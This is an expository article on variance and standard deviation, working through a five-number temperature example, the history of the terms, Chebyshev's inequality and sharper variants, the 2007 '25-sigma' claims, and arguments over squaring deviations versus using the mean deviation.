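# Variance and standard deviation: Chebyshev's inequality, the case for squaring, and the objections

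## What variance and standard deviation measure

Variance and standard deviation measure how widely a quantity scatters around its mean. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. In probability theory they describe an uncertain quantity before anyone observes it. In statistics people compute them from data, such as repeated measurements of a star's position, the heights of a population or the daily changes in a share price.

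An example from Nassim Taleb, a professor of risk engineering, shows how the measures work. In *Standard Deviation* (2014), an essay proposing to retire the measure from common use, he asks how to state the "average daily variations" of a town's temperature over five days. He supposes that the changes were −23, 7, −3, 20 and −1.

### Mean, deviation and moment

A distribution is the list of values that a random quantity X can take, with their probabilities. (For a quantity that varies continuously, a curve takes the place of the list and integrals take the place of sums.) The five temperature changes become a distribution if each has probability 1/5. The mean, or expected value, is the probability-weighted average of the values:

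μ = E[X] = Σ pᵢxᵢ

The mean here is (−23 + 7 − 3 + 20 − 1)/5 = 0. A deviation is a value minus the mean, X − μ, so each of these five numbers is its own deviation.

Averaging the deviations themselves is no use. The positive ones cancel the negative ones exactly, so E[X − μ] = 0 for every distribution, however wide. Any measure of spread has to remove the signs first, and the simplest way is to drop them. The result is the mean deviation, the expected absolute distance from the mean:

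mean deviation = E|X − μ| = (23 + 7 + 3 + 20 + 1)/5 = 10.8

Squaring also removes the signs, and gives the variance:

σ² = E[(X − μ)²] = (529 + 49 + 9 + 400 + 1)/5 = 988/5 = 197.6

If the changes are in degrees, the variance is in squared degrees, which are hard to picture. The standard deviation σ is the square root of the variance, so it is in degrees, and here it is √197.6 ≈ 14.1.

The two averages differ because squaring gives large deviations extra weight. In an example from *Measures of Scale*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a point 2 units from the mean adds 4 to the sum of squares, and a point 10 units away adds 100. Among the five temperature changes, −23 and 20 account for 43 of the 54 units of absolute deviation (about 80%) and 929 of the 988 units of squared deviation (about 94%).

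The moment of order p of a quantity X is the expected value of its p-th power, E[Xᵖ]. The absolute central moment of order p is the expected value of the p-th power of its distance from the mean, E|X − μ|ᵖ. The mean is the first moment, and the mean deviation and the variance are the absolute central moments of orders 1 and 2. Higher orders can be used too, and at order 4 the two largest temperature changes account for more than 99% of the total.

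The median absolute deviation works differently, since it uses ranks and takes no average at all. One finds the median m, the middle value, then the distance of each value from m, and then the median of those distances:

median absolute deviation = median |X − m|

In order, the five numbers are −23, −3, −1, 7 and 20, so the median is −1. The distances from it are 22, 2, 0, 8 and 21, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 8. (Measured from the mean of 0, the median distance would be 7.) If a clerk mistypes −23 as −230, the median absolute deviation is still 8, while the mean deviation jumps from 10.8 to 75.4 and the standard deviation from 14.1 to 94.6. Taleb uses the abbreviation MAD for the mean deviation, while NIST uses it for the median absolute deviation.

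### Two consequences of the algebra

Expanding the square gives a second formula for the variance. Since (X − μ)² = X² − 2μX + μ², and since E[X] = μ,

E[(X − μ)²] = E[X²] − 2μ·μ + μ² = E[X²] − μ²

In words, the variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The same expansion works for distances from any other point a:

E[(X − a)²] = σ² + (μ − a)²

This version appears in the British statistician Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, first published in 1911. It follows that the average squared distance is smallest when measured from the mean. Measured from 2 instead of their mean, 0, the five numbers have an average squared distance of 201.6, which is 197.6 + 2². The average absolute distance is smallest when measured from the median. For the five numbers, it is 10.6 from the median and 10.8 from the mean.

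The formula also settles which of the two measures is larger. Let D = |X − μ| be the absolute deviation, whose mean is the mean deviation and whose square is (X − μ)². Applying the formula to D gives

variance of D = σ² − (mean deviation)²

The variance minus the square of the mean deviation equals the variance of the absolute deviations. That cannot be negative, so the standard deviation is never below the mean deviation. For the five numbers, the difference is 197.6 − 10.8² = 80.96. The standard deviation and mean deviation are equal only when every deviation has the same size, as with a coin toss that pays +1 or −1. The more unequal the deviations, the further the standard deviation rises above the mean deviation, so the ratio of the two roughly indicates how much of the spread comes from a few large values.

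### The normal distribution and the ratio 1.25

The normal or Gaussian distribution is the bell curve

f(x) = (1/(σ√(2π))) · exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²))

The mean μ and standard deviation σ completely determine a normal distribution, with μ setting its centre and σ its width. About 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. Other distributions with the same σ can have quite different percentages.

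The standard deviation of any normal distribution is √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times its mean deviation. In units of σ, the mean deviation is twice the integral of z·exp(−z²/2)/√(2π) from zero to infinity. The integral of z·exp(−z²/2) over that range is 1, so the mean deviation is 2/√(2π) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations.

In *On the determination of the precision of observations* (1816), Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote the normal curve with a constant h, the "precision", equal to 1/(σ√2), and found that the average absolute error is 1/(h√π) and the average squared error is 1/(2h²). The root mean square error is therefore √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the mean absolute error. Gauss then tried his formulas on 48 errors in the astronomer Friedrich Bessel's observations of the Pole Star. The absolute errors add up to 60.46 seconds and their squares to 110.6, so the mean absolute error is 1.26 seconds, the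 root mean square error is 1.52 seconds, and their ratio is 1.21, close to the theoretical 1.25.

For the five temperature changes, the ratio is 14.1/10.8 = 1.30, also not far from 1.25, though five numbers are too few to show much. In finance, Taleb puts the ratio as high as 1.6 in models where volatility changes over time.

The median absolute deviation of a normal distribution is about 0.67σ. When NIST drew 10,000 random numbers from a normal distribution, the standard deviation was 0.997 and the median absolute deviation was 0.681. For 10,000 numbers from a double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, the figures were 1.417 and 0.706. The longer tails raised the standard deviation by about 40% and the median absolute deviation by about 4%.

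### Dividing by n or by n − 1

The calculation so far treats the five numbers as a whole distribution. Usually they would be a sample used to estimate the variance of a larger population. The population mean μ is then unknown, so the sample mean x̄ has to replace it.

The substitution makes the deviations too small. Of all possible points, x̄ is the one that minimises the sum of squares for this particular sample, so the sum around the true mean is larger unless the two happen to agree:

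Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)²

Over many samples of n independent draws, the left side averages nσ². The last term averages n times the variance of the sample mean, or n × σ²/n = σ². The sum of squares around x̄ must therefore average (n − 1)σ², so dividing it by n − 1 gives an estimate of the variance that is right on average. For the five numbers, the estimate is 988/4 = 247, and its square root is 15.7.

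Another way to see it is that the deviations from x̄ always add up to zero, so four of them determine the fifth, and only four carry independent information about the spread. David's *Early Sample Measures of Variability* (1998) credits Gauss with the general rule. Until 1823 Gauss had followed the standard practice of treating distances from a fitted value as the true errors. He then realised that fitting k unknown quantities puts k constraints on those distances, and that the sum of squares should be divided by n − k. For a plain average, k = 1.

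The correction is exact only for the variance. The square root of the corrected variance, s, is still too low on average, and in samples of five from a normal distribution it averages about 0.94σ. Measuring from x̄ also makes the mean deviation too small on average. David traces the formula for this error in normal samples to C. A. F. Peters, editor of *Astronomische Nachrichten*, who found in 1856 that the mean deviation averages √((n − 1)/n) times its true value. For n = 5 the factor is 0.89.

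The choice of divisor affects Taleb's example. Taleb describes the standard deviation as squaring each observation, averaging, and taking the root, which gives 14.1. The figure in the essay is 15.7, which comes from dividing by n − 1, and it is compared with a mean deviation of 10.8, which comes from dividing by n. This mixture is conventional, and NIST's formulas use the same two divisors, but it makes the two measures look further apart than they are. The ratio of 15.7 to 10.8 is 1.46. Dividing by n in both places gives 1.30, as does keeping 15.7 and correcting the mean deviation to 12.1 with Peters's factor. The divisors therefore account for about a third of the gap in Taleb's example. The rest is a real difference between the measures, and in a sample of a hundred the choice of divisor changes the standard deviation by only half a percent.

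| Measure | How to compute it | Value for the five numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean deviation | average distance from the mean, dividing by n | 10.8 |
| Median absolute deviation | middle distance from the median | 8 |
| Variance | average squared distance from the mean, dividing by n | 197.6 |
| Standard deviation | square root of that variance | 14.1 |
| Sample variance | sum of squared distances, dividing by n − 1 | 247 |
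| Sample standard deviation | square root of the sample variance | 15.7 |

### Where the names came from

Gauss defined what is now called the standard deviation in a Latin treatise of 1821. He called it the "mean error", although it is the square root of the mean of the squared errors. According to *From Gauss's mean error to Yule's standard error* (2021), a history of the terms, the English astronomer George Airy then used "mean error" in an 1861 textbook for the plain average of the absolute errors, and called Gauss's quantity the "error of mean square". The American astronomer William Chauvenet warned readers of an astronomical manual against confusing Gauss's mean error with the mean of the errors.

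The statistician Karl Pearson replaced these terms with "standard deviation". *Karl Pearson* (2008), an entry in the *Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, places his first use of it in a lecture of 31 January 1893. The earliest printed use listed in MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (S)* is in a paper Pearson published in 1894. Pearson was studying variation in living things, where a crab with an unusually broad forehead is not an error. Yule, in his textbook, also preferred the new term because the older names were too closely tied to errors of observation.

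The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher introduced the term "variance" a quarter of a century later. When two independent causes produce standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, their joint effect has standard deviation √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Because the squares add, Fisher (1918), in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, proposed working with the square of the standard deviation. This made it possible to calculate what percentage of the variance in human height, for example, each cause contributes.

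Taleb blames Pearson's term for a lasting confusion, because people hear "standard deviation" and think of the mean deviation. The two measures were already easy to mix up under the older name, as Chauvenet warned more than twenty years before Pearson's lecture. That matters little to Taleb's complaint, which is about how people read the number today.

Critics raise three objections to the standard deviation, and Taleb shares all of them. The first is that squaring is an arbitrary choice. Gauss conceded this when he adopted it, and Taleb sees no scientific reason to keep it in applied statistics now that computers have made every measure easy to calculate. The second is that people mistake the standard deviation for the mean deviation, an error that Taleb and the psychologist Daniel Goldstein report even among trained data scientists. The third concerns fat tails, meaning extremes so frequent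 or so large that a few observations can dominate a total or an estimate. Some fat-tailed distributions have a finite mean deviation but an infinite variance, and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot was proposing such models to sceptical economists in the 1960s.

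## Chebyshev's inequality: proof, worst cases and sharper versions

The figures of 68% and 95% within one and two standard deviations hold for the normal distribution and can fail badly for others. Chebyshev's inequality, named after the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, holds for every distribution with a finite variance. For any k > 0, the probability that a quantity X lies k or more standard deviations from its mean is at most 1/k²:

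P(|X − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k²

By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 75% of the probability lies within two standard deviations of the mean, and at least 88.9% within three, whatever the shape of the distribution. For distances of one standard deviation or less, the inequality is true but useless, since its upper bound on the probability of being at least that far from the mean is 1 or more.

### The proof

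The proof starts from a simpler result, named after Chebyshev's student Andrei Markov, about quantities that are never negative. If Y ≥ 0 and a > 0, then

P(Y ≥ a) ≤ E[Y]/a

To see why, let Z equal a whenever Y is at least a, and 0 otherwise. Z is never larger than Y, so its mean, a × P(Y ≥ a), is at most E[Y]. Dividing by a gives Markov's inequality. For example, if nobody in a town has a negative income and the average is 30,000, at most a tenth of the inhabitants can have incomes of 300,000 or more.

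*Chebyshev's Inequality*, a set of course notes for EECS 70 at the University of California, Berkeley, explains Markov's bound with a seesaw that balances at the mean. To get as much weight as possible at or beyond k times the mean, one puts that weight exactly at k times the mean and the rest at zero, as far to the other side as a non-negative quantity can go. The seesaw then balances with 1/k of the weight at the far point, which is the most the bound allows.

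Chebyshev's inequality follows from applying Markov's inequality to the squared deviation (X − μ)², whose mean is the variance σ². X is at least kσ from μ exactly when (X − μ)² is at least k²σ², and by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most σ²/(k²σ²) = 1/k².

The five temperature changes from the previous section illustrate the proof. Their squared deviations add up to 988, and σ is 14.1. A change at least 1.5σ, or 21.1 degrees, from the mean has a squared deviation of at least 444.6. Three such changes would need a total of at least 1,333.8, so at most two of the five can be that far out. Only one is, the fall of 23 degrees. The proof overestimates because it counts the other four changes as zero, although they contribute 459 of the 988, and counts the 23-degree fall as if it were only 21.1 degrees.

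The argument requires only a finite variance. The distribution may be lopsided, have several peaks or consist of a few isolated values. If the variance is infinite, the inequality gives no information.

### What Bienaymé and Chebyshev were proving

The French statistician Irénée-Jules Bienaymé published the argument in 1853, in a dispute about least squares, the fitting method that minimizes the sum of squared errors. Pierre-Simon Laplace had justified the method for any law of error, provided there are many observations. That August, the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy denied this before the Academy of Sciences in Paris. Bienaymé answered three weeks later in *Considérations à l'appui de la découverte de Laplace*.

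Bienaymé's reply concerned the error of a fitted value, which is a weighted sum of many separate errors. The mean square of this combined error shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of observations n grows. Any error beyond a fixed limit has a square at least as large as the limit's square, so the probability of such errors is at most the mean square divided by the square of the limit. That probability therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Least squares minimizes the mean square, and so keeps the probable errors within the narrowest limits.

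Cauchy had pointed to laws of error with no finite mean square, such as the curve 1/(π(1 + x²)). Bienaymé accepted that the argument excludes them, but replied that no ordinary maker would sell an instrument with such errors. Half its errors would be smaller than one unit, yet one in ten would be larger than six. The odds of at least one such large error are about 2 to 1 in ten observations and 7 to 1 in twenty, so an attentive observer would soon reject the instrument. This is a good answer for telescopes, which an astronomer can repair or replace. It has less force for share prices or insurance losses, where the extreme values are real and would remain however they were measured.

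Chebyshev had a different purpose, which was to prove the law of large numbers, the theorem that averages settle down as observations accumulate, with an explicit limit on the error. Seneta (2013), in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*, recounts that in 1846 Chebyshev had complained that Siméon Denis Poisson's proof gave no such limit. Chebyshev's *Des Valeurs Moyennes* (1867) supplied a proof that did. It shows that a sum of independent quantities lies within α standard deviations of its mean with probability greater than 1 − 1/α². Chebyshev expanded the square of the sum's deviation from its mean and found the mean of that square. He then dropped every term in which the squared ratio of the deviation to α standard deviations was below 1, and replaced that squared ratio with 1 in the rest. Poisson's theorem and Jacob Bernoulli's older one follow as special cases.

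The short proof gives a less precise bound. Bernoulli asked how many trials are needed for odds of 1,000 to 1 that an event with probability 0.6 occurs in 58% to 62% of them. Chebyshev's inequality gives 600,600. According to Seneta, the longer method for counts of successes that Chebyshev published in 1846 gives 12,242, and the true minimum is 6,491.

When Joseph Liouville published Chebyshev's paper in his journal, he placed Bienaymé's immediately before it. Bingham (2021), in *The life, work and legacy of P. L. Chebyshev*, finds it remarkable that the inequality was still named after Chebyshev. Chebyshev wrote a few years later that his 1867 proof was only one result of Bienaymé's method. Sheynin (2018), in *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay*, reports Markov's view that Bienaymé had indicated the main idea under some restrictions, and that Chebyshev was the first to formulate the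 inequality clearly and justify it. This view fits the two papers, since Bienaymé's contains the essential step as part of a defence of least squares but never sets it out as a theorem.

### A distribution that attains the bound

Nobody can improve on 1/k² without assuming more, because for every k ≥ 1 there is a distribution that reaches it exactly. It has three values:

| Value | Probability |
|---|---|
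| μ − kσ | 1/(2k²) |
| μ | 1 − 1/k² |
| μ + kσ | 1/(2k²) |

For k ≥ 1, a quantity attains Chebyshev's bound if it takes the values μ − kσ and μ + kσ with probability 1/(2k²) each and otherwise equals its mean μ. The two outer values have squared deviation k²σ² and total probability 1/k², which is Chebyshev's bound, and the variance is k²σ² × 1/k² = σ². For k = 3, the quantity equals its mean with probability 8/9 and lies three standard deviations above or below it with probability 1/18 each. *Topics in Ramsey Theory* (2014) works the same example with the values 0, a and −a.

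Chebyshev's inequality holds with equality for this distribution because the inner values have no squared deviation to discard and the outer ones lie exactly on the limit. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, note that equality requires the distance from the mean to be always either 0 or k standard deviations. So for each k > 1 the worst case is unique, apart from the choice of μ and σ.

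It is also a different distribution for each k. The one that reaches 11.1% at k = 3 still has 11.1% of its probability beyond two standard deviations, where the bound is 25%, and nothing at all beyond four, where the bound is 6.25%. No distribution reaches the bound at every k. If it did, its variance in units of σ² would be

∫₀^∞ 2k · P(|X − μ| ≥ kσ) dk = 1 + ∫₁^∞ (2/k) dk

which is infinite, although by definition it has to be 1. For any one distribution with a finite variance, the actual probability therefore becomes negligible compared with 1/k² as k grows.

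*Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (Roos, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2020) addresses the complaint that only "pathological distributions" attain bounds of this kind. In many practical problems people know more than the mean and variance, for example that demand for a product cannot be negative, so the paper builds bounds from a known range and the mean deviation instead. Chebyshev's inequality is still valid, but the complaint is a reason to use further knowledge where there is any. The most useful kinds are which side of the mean the deviation falls on and how many peaks the distribution has.

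### Deviations on one side only

A lender fears losses and does not mind unexpected gains. It is tempting to take half of Chebyshev's bound for the probability of a deviation on one side, and for a symmetric distribution that is correct. For distributions in general it is wrong. The right bound carries the name of the Italian mathematician Francesco Paolo Cantelli, who published it in 1928:

P(X − μ ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

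Ion and colleagues give a two-line proof. The variable Z = (X − μ)/σ has mean 0 and variance 1. If Z is at least k, then 1 + kZ is at least 1 + k², and its square is at least (1 + k²)². The mean of (1 + kZ)² is 1 + 2k·0 + k²·1 = 1 + k². By Markov's inequality, the probability that Z is at least k is at most (1 + k²)/(1 + k²)² = 1/(1 + k²).

In the worst case, X takes only two values. It lies k standard deviations above its mean with probability 1/(1 + k²) and σ/k below it otherwise. For k = 3, X is three standard deviations above the mean 10% of the time and a third of a standard deviation below it the other 90%. Halving Chebyshev's bound would give 5.6% for the higher value, which is too low. With the signs reversed, this is an investment that makes a small gain on nine days out of ten and a loss nine times as large on the tenth.

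Chebyshev had already solved an equivalent mechanical problem in *Sur les valeurs limites des intégrales* (1874). The density of a straight rod varies in an unknown way, but the rod's length, weight, centre of gravity and moment of inertia are known. The problem is to find the least and greatest possible weight of a section at one end. If the whole rod weighs 1, weight corresponds to probability, the centre of gravity to the mean and the moment of inertia to the variance. If the section ends a distance t short of the centre of gravity, and t is large enough, Chebyshev's upper limit on its weight is σ²/(σ² + t²), which is 1/(1 + k²) when t = kσ.

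Cantelli's inequality implies that the mean and median of a distribution differ by at most one standard deviation. If the median were more than σ above the mean, the inequality would make the probability of a value at or above the median less than 1/2, but by definition that probability is at least 1/2. The same argument works when the median is below the mean.

### Distributions with a single peak

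Many distributions have one peak, or mode, with a density that never increases as one moves away from it. They may also have a lump of probability at the peak itself. Chebyshev's three-point distribution is not of this type, since it has separate lumps far from the centre. Ruling such cases out cuts the bound by more than half. For any single-peaked distribution and any k of at least √(8/3) ≈ 1.63,

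P(|X − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 4/(9k²)

The mathematicians D. F. Vysochanskij and Y. I. Petunin published this inequality in 1980.

The factor 4/9 is easiest to derive when the distribution is symmetric about its peak. Set the mean to 0 and σ to 1. Every symmetric single-peaked distribution is a mixture of flat blocks centred on the peak, together with a possible lump there. A flat block that runs from −c to c has variance c²/3. Give one such block the weight w and put the remaining probability at 0. The total variance is then wc²/3, and it equals 1 if w = 3/c². Of the block, a share 1 − k/c lies beyond ±k, so the probability beyond ±k is

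(3/c²)(1 − k/c)

A wider block has a larger share beyond ±k but must have a smaller weight. The probability beyond ±k is largest when c = 3k/2, where it equals 4/(9k²), and Ion and colleagues show that mixing blocks of different widths cannot make it larger. For k = 3, the worst case has 85.2% of its probability at the mean and spreads the other 14.8% evenly between −4.5 and 4.5. A third of that 14.8%, or 4.9% of the total probability, lies beyond ±3.

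Gauss had proved a bound with the same factor in 1823, three decades before Bienaymé's paper, for distances measured from the peak. In a lopsided distribution the peak and the mean are in different places, so Gauss's result does not directly bound deviations from the mean. Vysochanskij and Petunin showed that the same factor holds for those deviations when k is above 1.63. For k between 1 and 1.63, lopsided distributions can exceed that bound, and the correct one is 4/(3k²) − 1/3. Pukelsheim (1994), in *The Three Sigma Rule*, derives Vysochanskij and Petunin's inequality from Gauss's by elementary calculus. The rule of the title is that at least 95% of a single-peaked distribution lies within three standard deviations of the mean, since 4/81 is just under 5%.

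The table compares the two bounds with the exact figures for the normal distribution, counting deviations on both sides.

| k | Chebyshev, any shape | Vysochanskij-Petunin, one peak | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 11.1% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 4.9% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 4% | 1.8% | 0.000057% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.44% | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ % |

To guarantee covering 95% of the probability, an interval around the mean must extend 4.47 standard deviations each way for an arbitrary distribution, 2.98 for a single-peaked one and 1.96 for a normal one. Further out, the assumption about shape matters far more. Between k = 5 and k = 10 standard deviations, the bounds on the tail probability for arbitrary and single-peaked distributions both fall by a factor of four, while the normal tail probability falls by a factor of nearly 4 × 10¹⁶.

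That choice makes a large difference for share prices. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits a normal distribution to 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 2015 to 2022, with a mean of 0.031% and a standard deviation of 1.187%. Under the fitted curve, a fall like the one in the crash of March 2020 should occur once every 2.74 × 10¹⁴ years. That frequency corresponds to a fall of about 8.5 standard deviations, for which Cantelli's bound is about one day in 70. Such falls are much rarer than the bound, but the normal estimate is absurdly low, even though the fitted data include the crash.

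### When the mean and standard deviation come from a sample

All these inequalities assume that μ and σ are known. In practice people usually estimate them, and it is not safe to put the estimates into the formula. In the worst case for k = 10, the variable equals its mean 99% of the time, so a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no other value. The sample standard deviation is then zero, and Chebyshev's formula, applied to the sample figures, gives zero probability to the extreme values that occur the other 1% of the time.

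J. G. Saw, M. C. K. Yang and T. C. Mo found a valid replacement in 1984. Suppose there are N observations with mean x̄ and sample standard deviation s (dividing by N − 1), and the question is how far the next observation may fall from x̄. If all N + 1 values come from the same distribution and their order carries no information, the newest is equally likely to hold any rank among them. The counting argument that limited the five temperature changes also limits how many of the N + 1 values can lie far from their common mean, and therefore the chance that the newest is one of them. Expressed in terms of x̄ and s, the result is

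P(|next value − x̄| ≥ ks) ≤ ⌊(N + 1)(N² − 1 + Nk²)/(N²k²)⌋/(N + 1)

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. For large N the right-hand side is roughly 1/k² + 1/N. At k = 3 the bound is 18.2% with ten observations and 11.9% with a hundred, against Chebyshev's 11.1%.

The important difference is that the bound never falls below 1/(N + 1), however large k is, because the next value may be the one exceptional value among all N + 1. With ten observations, the bound is 9.1% at both k = 5 and k = 25. Guaranteeing 99% coverage this way therefore requires at least 99 observations. But the inequality does not require the true variance to be finite, since it uses only the observed values.

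*Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* (Stellato et al., 2015) extends the result to several quantities measured together, using an ellipsoid in place of the interval, and shows that the bound approaches the ordinary Chebyshev bound as the sample grows. Every version assumes that the next value resembles the earlier ones, so a standard deviation from a calm year in the markets gives no guarantee about a panic.

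### The 25-standard-deviation days of August 2007

In August 2007 Goldman Sachs announced that its hedge fund GEO had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, its finance chief, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean an event that happens once in 100,000 years.

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated how rarely large daily losses would occur if losses followed the normal distribution. With 250 trading days to a year, a loss of five standard deviations or more would occur on one day in about 13,900 years, and a loss of seven or more on one day in 3.1 billion years. For a loss of eight or more, the expected wait is longer than the age of the universe. For 25, the daily probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸, or one day in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, which Dowd and colleagues compare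 to winning the national lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. A loss expected once in 100,000 years would be only about 5.4 standard deviations.

The obvious defence is that market losses have fatter tails than the normal curve. Dowd and colleagues dismiss this in a footnote as "true but irrelevant", because a probability of 10⁻³⁶ would be just as hopeless as one of 10⁻¹³⁶. For a single day, this dismissal is too quick. Chebyshev's inequality allows a loss of 25 standard deviations to have a probability as high as 1/625, or one day in two and a half years. Only an extreme distribution reaches that bound, but less contrived ones also give probabilities far above 10⁻³⁶. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails and a finite variance, produces such a loss about once in 300 years.

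Viniar, however, spoke of several days in a row, which fat tails alone cannot explain. If "several" means three, the days are independent and σ is correct, the probability of three 25σ moves is at most (1/625)³, or 1 in 244 million, for any distribution. At 250 trading days a year, that is at most about once in a million years, and it would be vastly rarer for the t distribution. The standard deviation in the bank's model was too small for those days, or the days were not independent, or both.

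Both faults are likely to occur together when volatility changes over time, because turbulent days have a larger standard deviation than the long-run figure and come in clusters. If the true standard deviation that month was ten times the model's, the moves were 2.5 standard deviations, and Chebyshev's bound for each day is 16%. The model's σ was presumably also an estimate from past data. With one year of returns, the sample version of the inequality cannot give a bound below 1 in 251 for a single day. An error in the estimate would also carry over from one day to the next, so multiplying the daily probabilities would be invalid. Viniar conceded that the experience "makes you reassess how big the extreme moves can be".

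Taleb had met the same excuse nine years earlier, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed and at least two of its partners spoke of a "10 sigma" event. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) he answers with what he calls Wittgenstein's ruler. Someone who measures a table with an unreliable ruler may be learning about the ruler, not the table. A one-day loss of ten standard deviations has a probability of about 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ under the normal distribution and about 1 in 4,800 under the t distribution with three degrees of freedom. By Bayes' rule, which gives the odds on two explanations after new evidence, someone who favoured the normal distribution over the t distribution by a million to one before such a loss should afterwards be more than ten trillion to one against it.

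## Why square the deviations? The objection that the choice is arbitrary

Chebyshev's inequality gives a guarantee in terms of the variance, and this can look like a reason for measuring spread with squares. It is a weak reason, because the proof uses very little about the square. Markov's inequality applies to anything that is never negative, so it applies to any non-negative, increasing function g of the distance from the mean. If the distance is at least t, then g of the distance is at least g(t). Therefore, wherever g(t) is positive,

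P(|X − μ| ≥ t) ≤ E[g(|X − μ|)]/g(t)

Taking g(x) = x² gives Chebyshev's inequality. Taking g(x) = x gives an inequality for the mean deviation, and g(x) = x⁴ gives one for the fourth moment.

Critics can argue that the mean deviation already measures how far a quantity typically lies from its mean, without squares or a square root. The loss from a mistake is also often proportional to the absolute error. *Why squared error?*, a blog post, gives the example of a buyer who misjudges the future price of a stock and loses money in proportion to the error, not to its square. Preferring the square therefore requires some advantage particular to it. Chebyshev's inequality is not such an advantage, since every other power comes with the same kind of guarantee.

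### Tail bounds of every order

The table shows the bounds that the general inequality, with g(x) = xᵖ, gives on the probability of lying three or more standard deviations from the mean. It covers the normal distribution and Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Order p | Normal | Student's t, three degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean deviation) | 0.266 | 0.212 |
| 2 (Chebyshev) | 0.111 | 0.111 |
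| 4 | 0.037 | no bound |
| 6 | 0.021 | no bound |
| 8 | 0.016 | no bound |
| 10 | 0.016 | no bound |
| 12 | 0.020 | no bound |
| True probability | 0.0027 | 0.014 |

For the normal distribution, order 2 is far from the best. Raising the order from p to p + 2 multiplies the bound at k standard deviations by (p + 1)/k², which tightens the bound as long as p + 1 is less than k². At three standard deviations, the best even orders are 8 and 10, which tie. At five, they are 24 and 26, which give a bound of about 0.000005. Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.04 there, and the true probability is about 0.0000006.

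For the t distribution, order 2 is the best whole number only because every moment from the third upwards is infinite. The best order therefore depends on the distribution and the distance, and someone who knew the distribution well enough to choose the order would not need the inequality. In the extreme case, g is a step function, equal to 0 below t and 1 from t onwards. Then E[g(|X − μ|)] is the tail probability itself, so the inequality is exact but useless, because calculating the bound requires already knowing that probability.

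Chebyshev's bound cannot be improved without knowing more than the mean and the variance, but this does not single out the square, because the bound of every other order is also the best possible given the mean and the absolute moment of that order. In the three-point distribution that attains Chebyshev's bound, the distance from the mean is t with some probability q and otherwise 0. The absolute moment of order p about the mean is therefore q·tᵖ. Dividing by tᵖ gives a bound of q, which is exactly the probability of a deviation of at least t.

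### Bounds from the mean deviation

Write d for the mean deviation. The bound of order 1 is

P(|X − μ| ≥ t) ≤ d/t

The probability that a value lies at least t from the mean is at most d/t, where d is the mean deviation. This bound is smaller than Chebyshev's σ²/t² whenever t is less than σ²/d, which is σ/d standard deviations. For a normal distribution, that is only 1.25 standard deviations. At one standard deviation, the bound from the mean deviation is 80% and Chebyshev's is 100%, while the actual probability is 32%. At three, the bound from the mean deviation is more than twice Chebyshev's.

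The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean deviation grows as a few large values come to dominate. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives the extreme example of a million observations that are all −1 except for one of 1,000,000. Their mean is almost zero, their mean deviation is about 2 and their standard deviation is about 1,000, so the ratio is about 500.

| Distance t | Mean-deviation bound | Chebyshev's bound | True proportion |
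|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.00067 | 0.11 | 0.000001 |
| 100,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 500,000 | 0.000004 | 0.000004 | 0.000001 |
| 999,999 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

At a distance of 100,000, the mean deviation gives a bound one fifth of Chebyshev's, though still twenty times the true proportion. The two bounds are equal at half a million, and Chebyshev's is almost exact at the outlier itself. The standard deviation of 1,000 is a strange description of the data, since 999,999 of the observations lie about 1 from the mean and the last lies a million away. But the mean deviation of 2 doesn't describe a set containing such a value well either.

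Real data can come close to this. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) fits a model with very fat tails to war casualties. For conflicts with more than 145,000 casualties, the model's standard deviation is 308 million, about three times the figure calculated directly from the recorded wars. The paper warns that the standard deviation becomes unreliable in such cases and recommends the mean deviation.

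The mean deviation has another advantage for one-sided questions. Halving Chebyshev's bound to get the probability of a deviation in one direction is a mistake, but halving the mean-deviation bound is correct. Deviations above and below the mean cancel, so each side contributes exactly d/2, and Markov's inequality applied to the upper side alone gives

P(X − μ ≥ t) ≤ d/(2t)

For a normal distribution, this bound is tighter than Cantelli's one-sided bound between about half a standard deviation and two standard deviations above the mean. At one standard deviation, it gives 40%, while Cantelli's gives 50% and the true probability is 16%. At three, it gives 13.3% and Cantelli's gives 10%.

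Roos and colleagues showed that d/(2t) is still the best possible bound when the range of the quantity is also known, provided that t is not too small. Suppose that demand for a product lies between 0 and 200, with a mean of 100 and a mean deviation of 20. The bound then cannot be improved for thresholds above 111. The probability that demand reaches 150 is at most 20/(2 × 50) = 20%, whereas Markov's inequality, which uses only the mean, gives 67%. The same information also implies that demand exceeds 100 at least 10% of the time, because the excess over 100 averages 10 and can never be more than 100.

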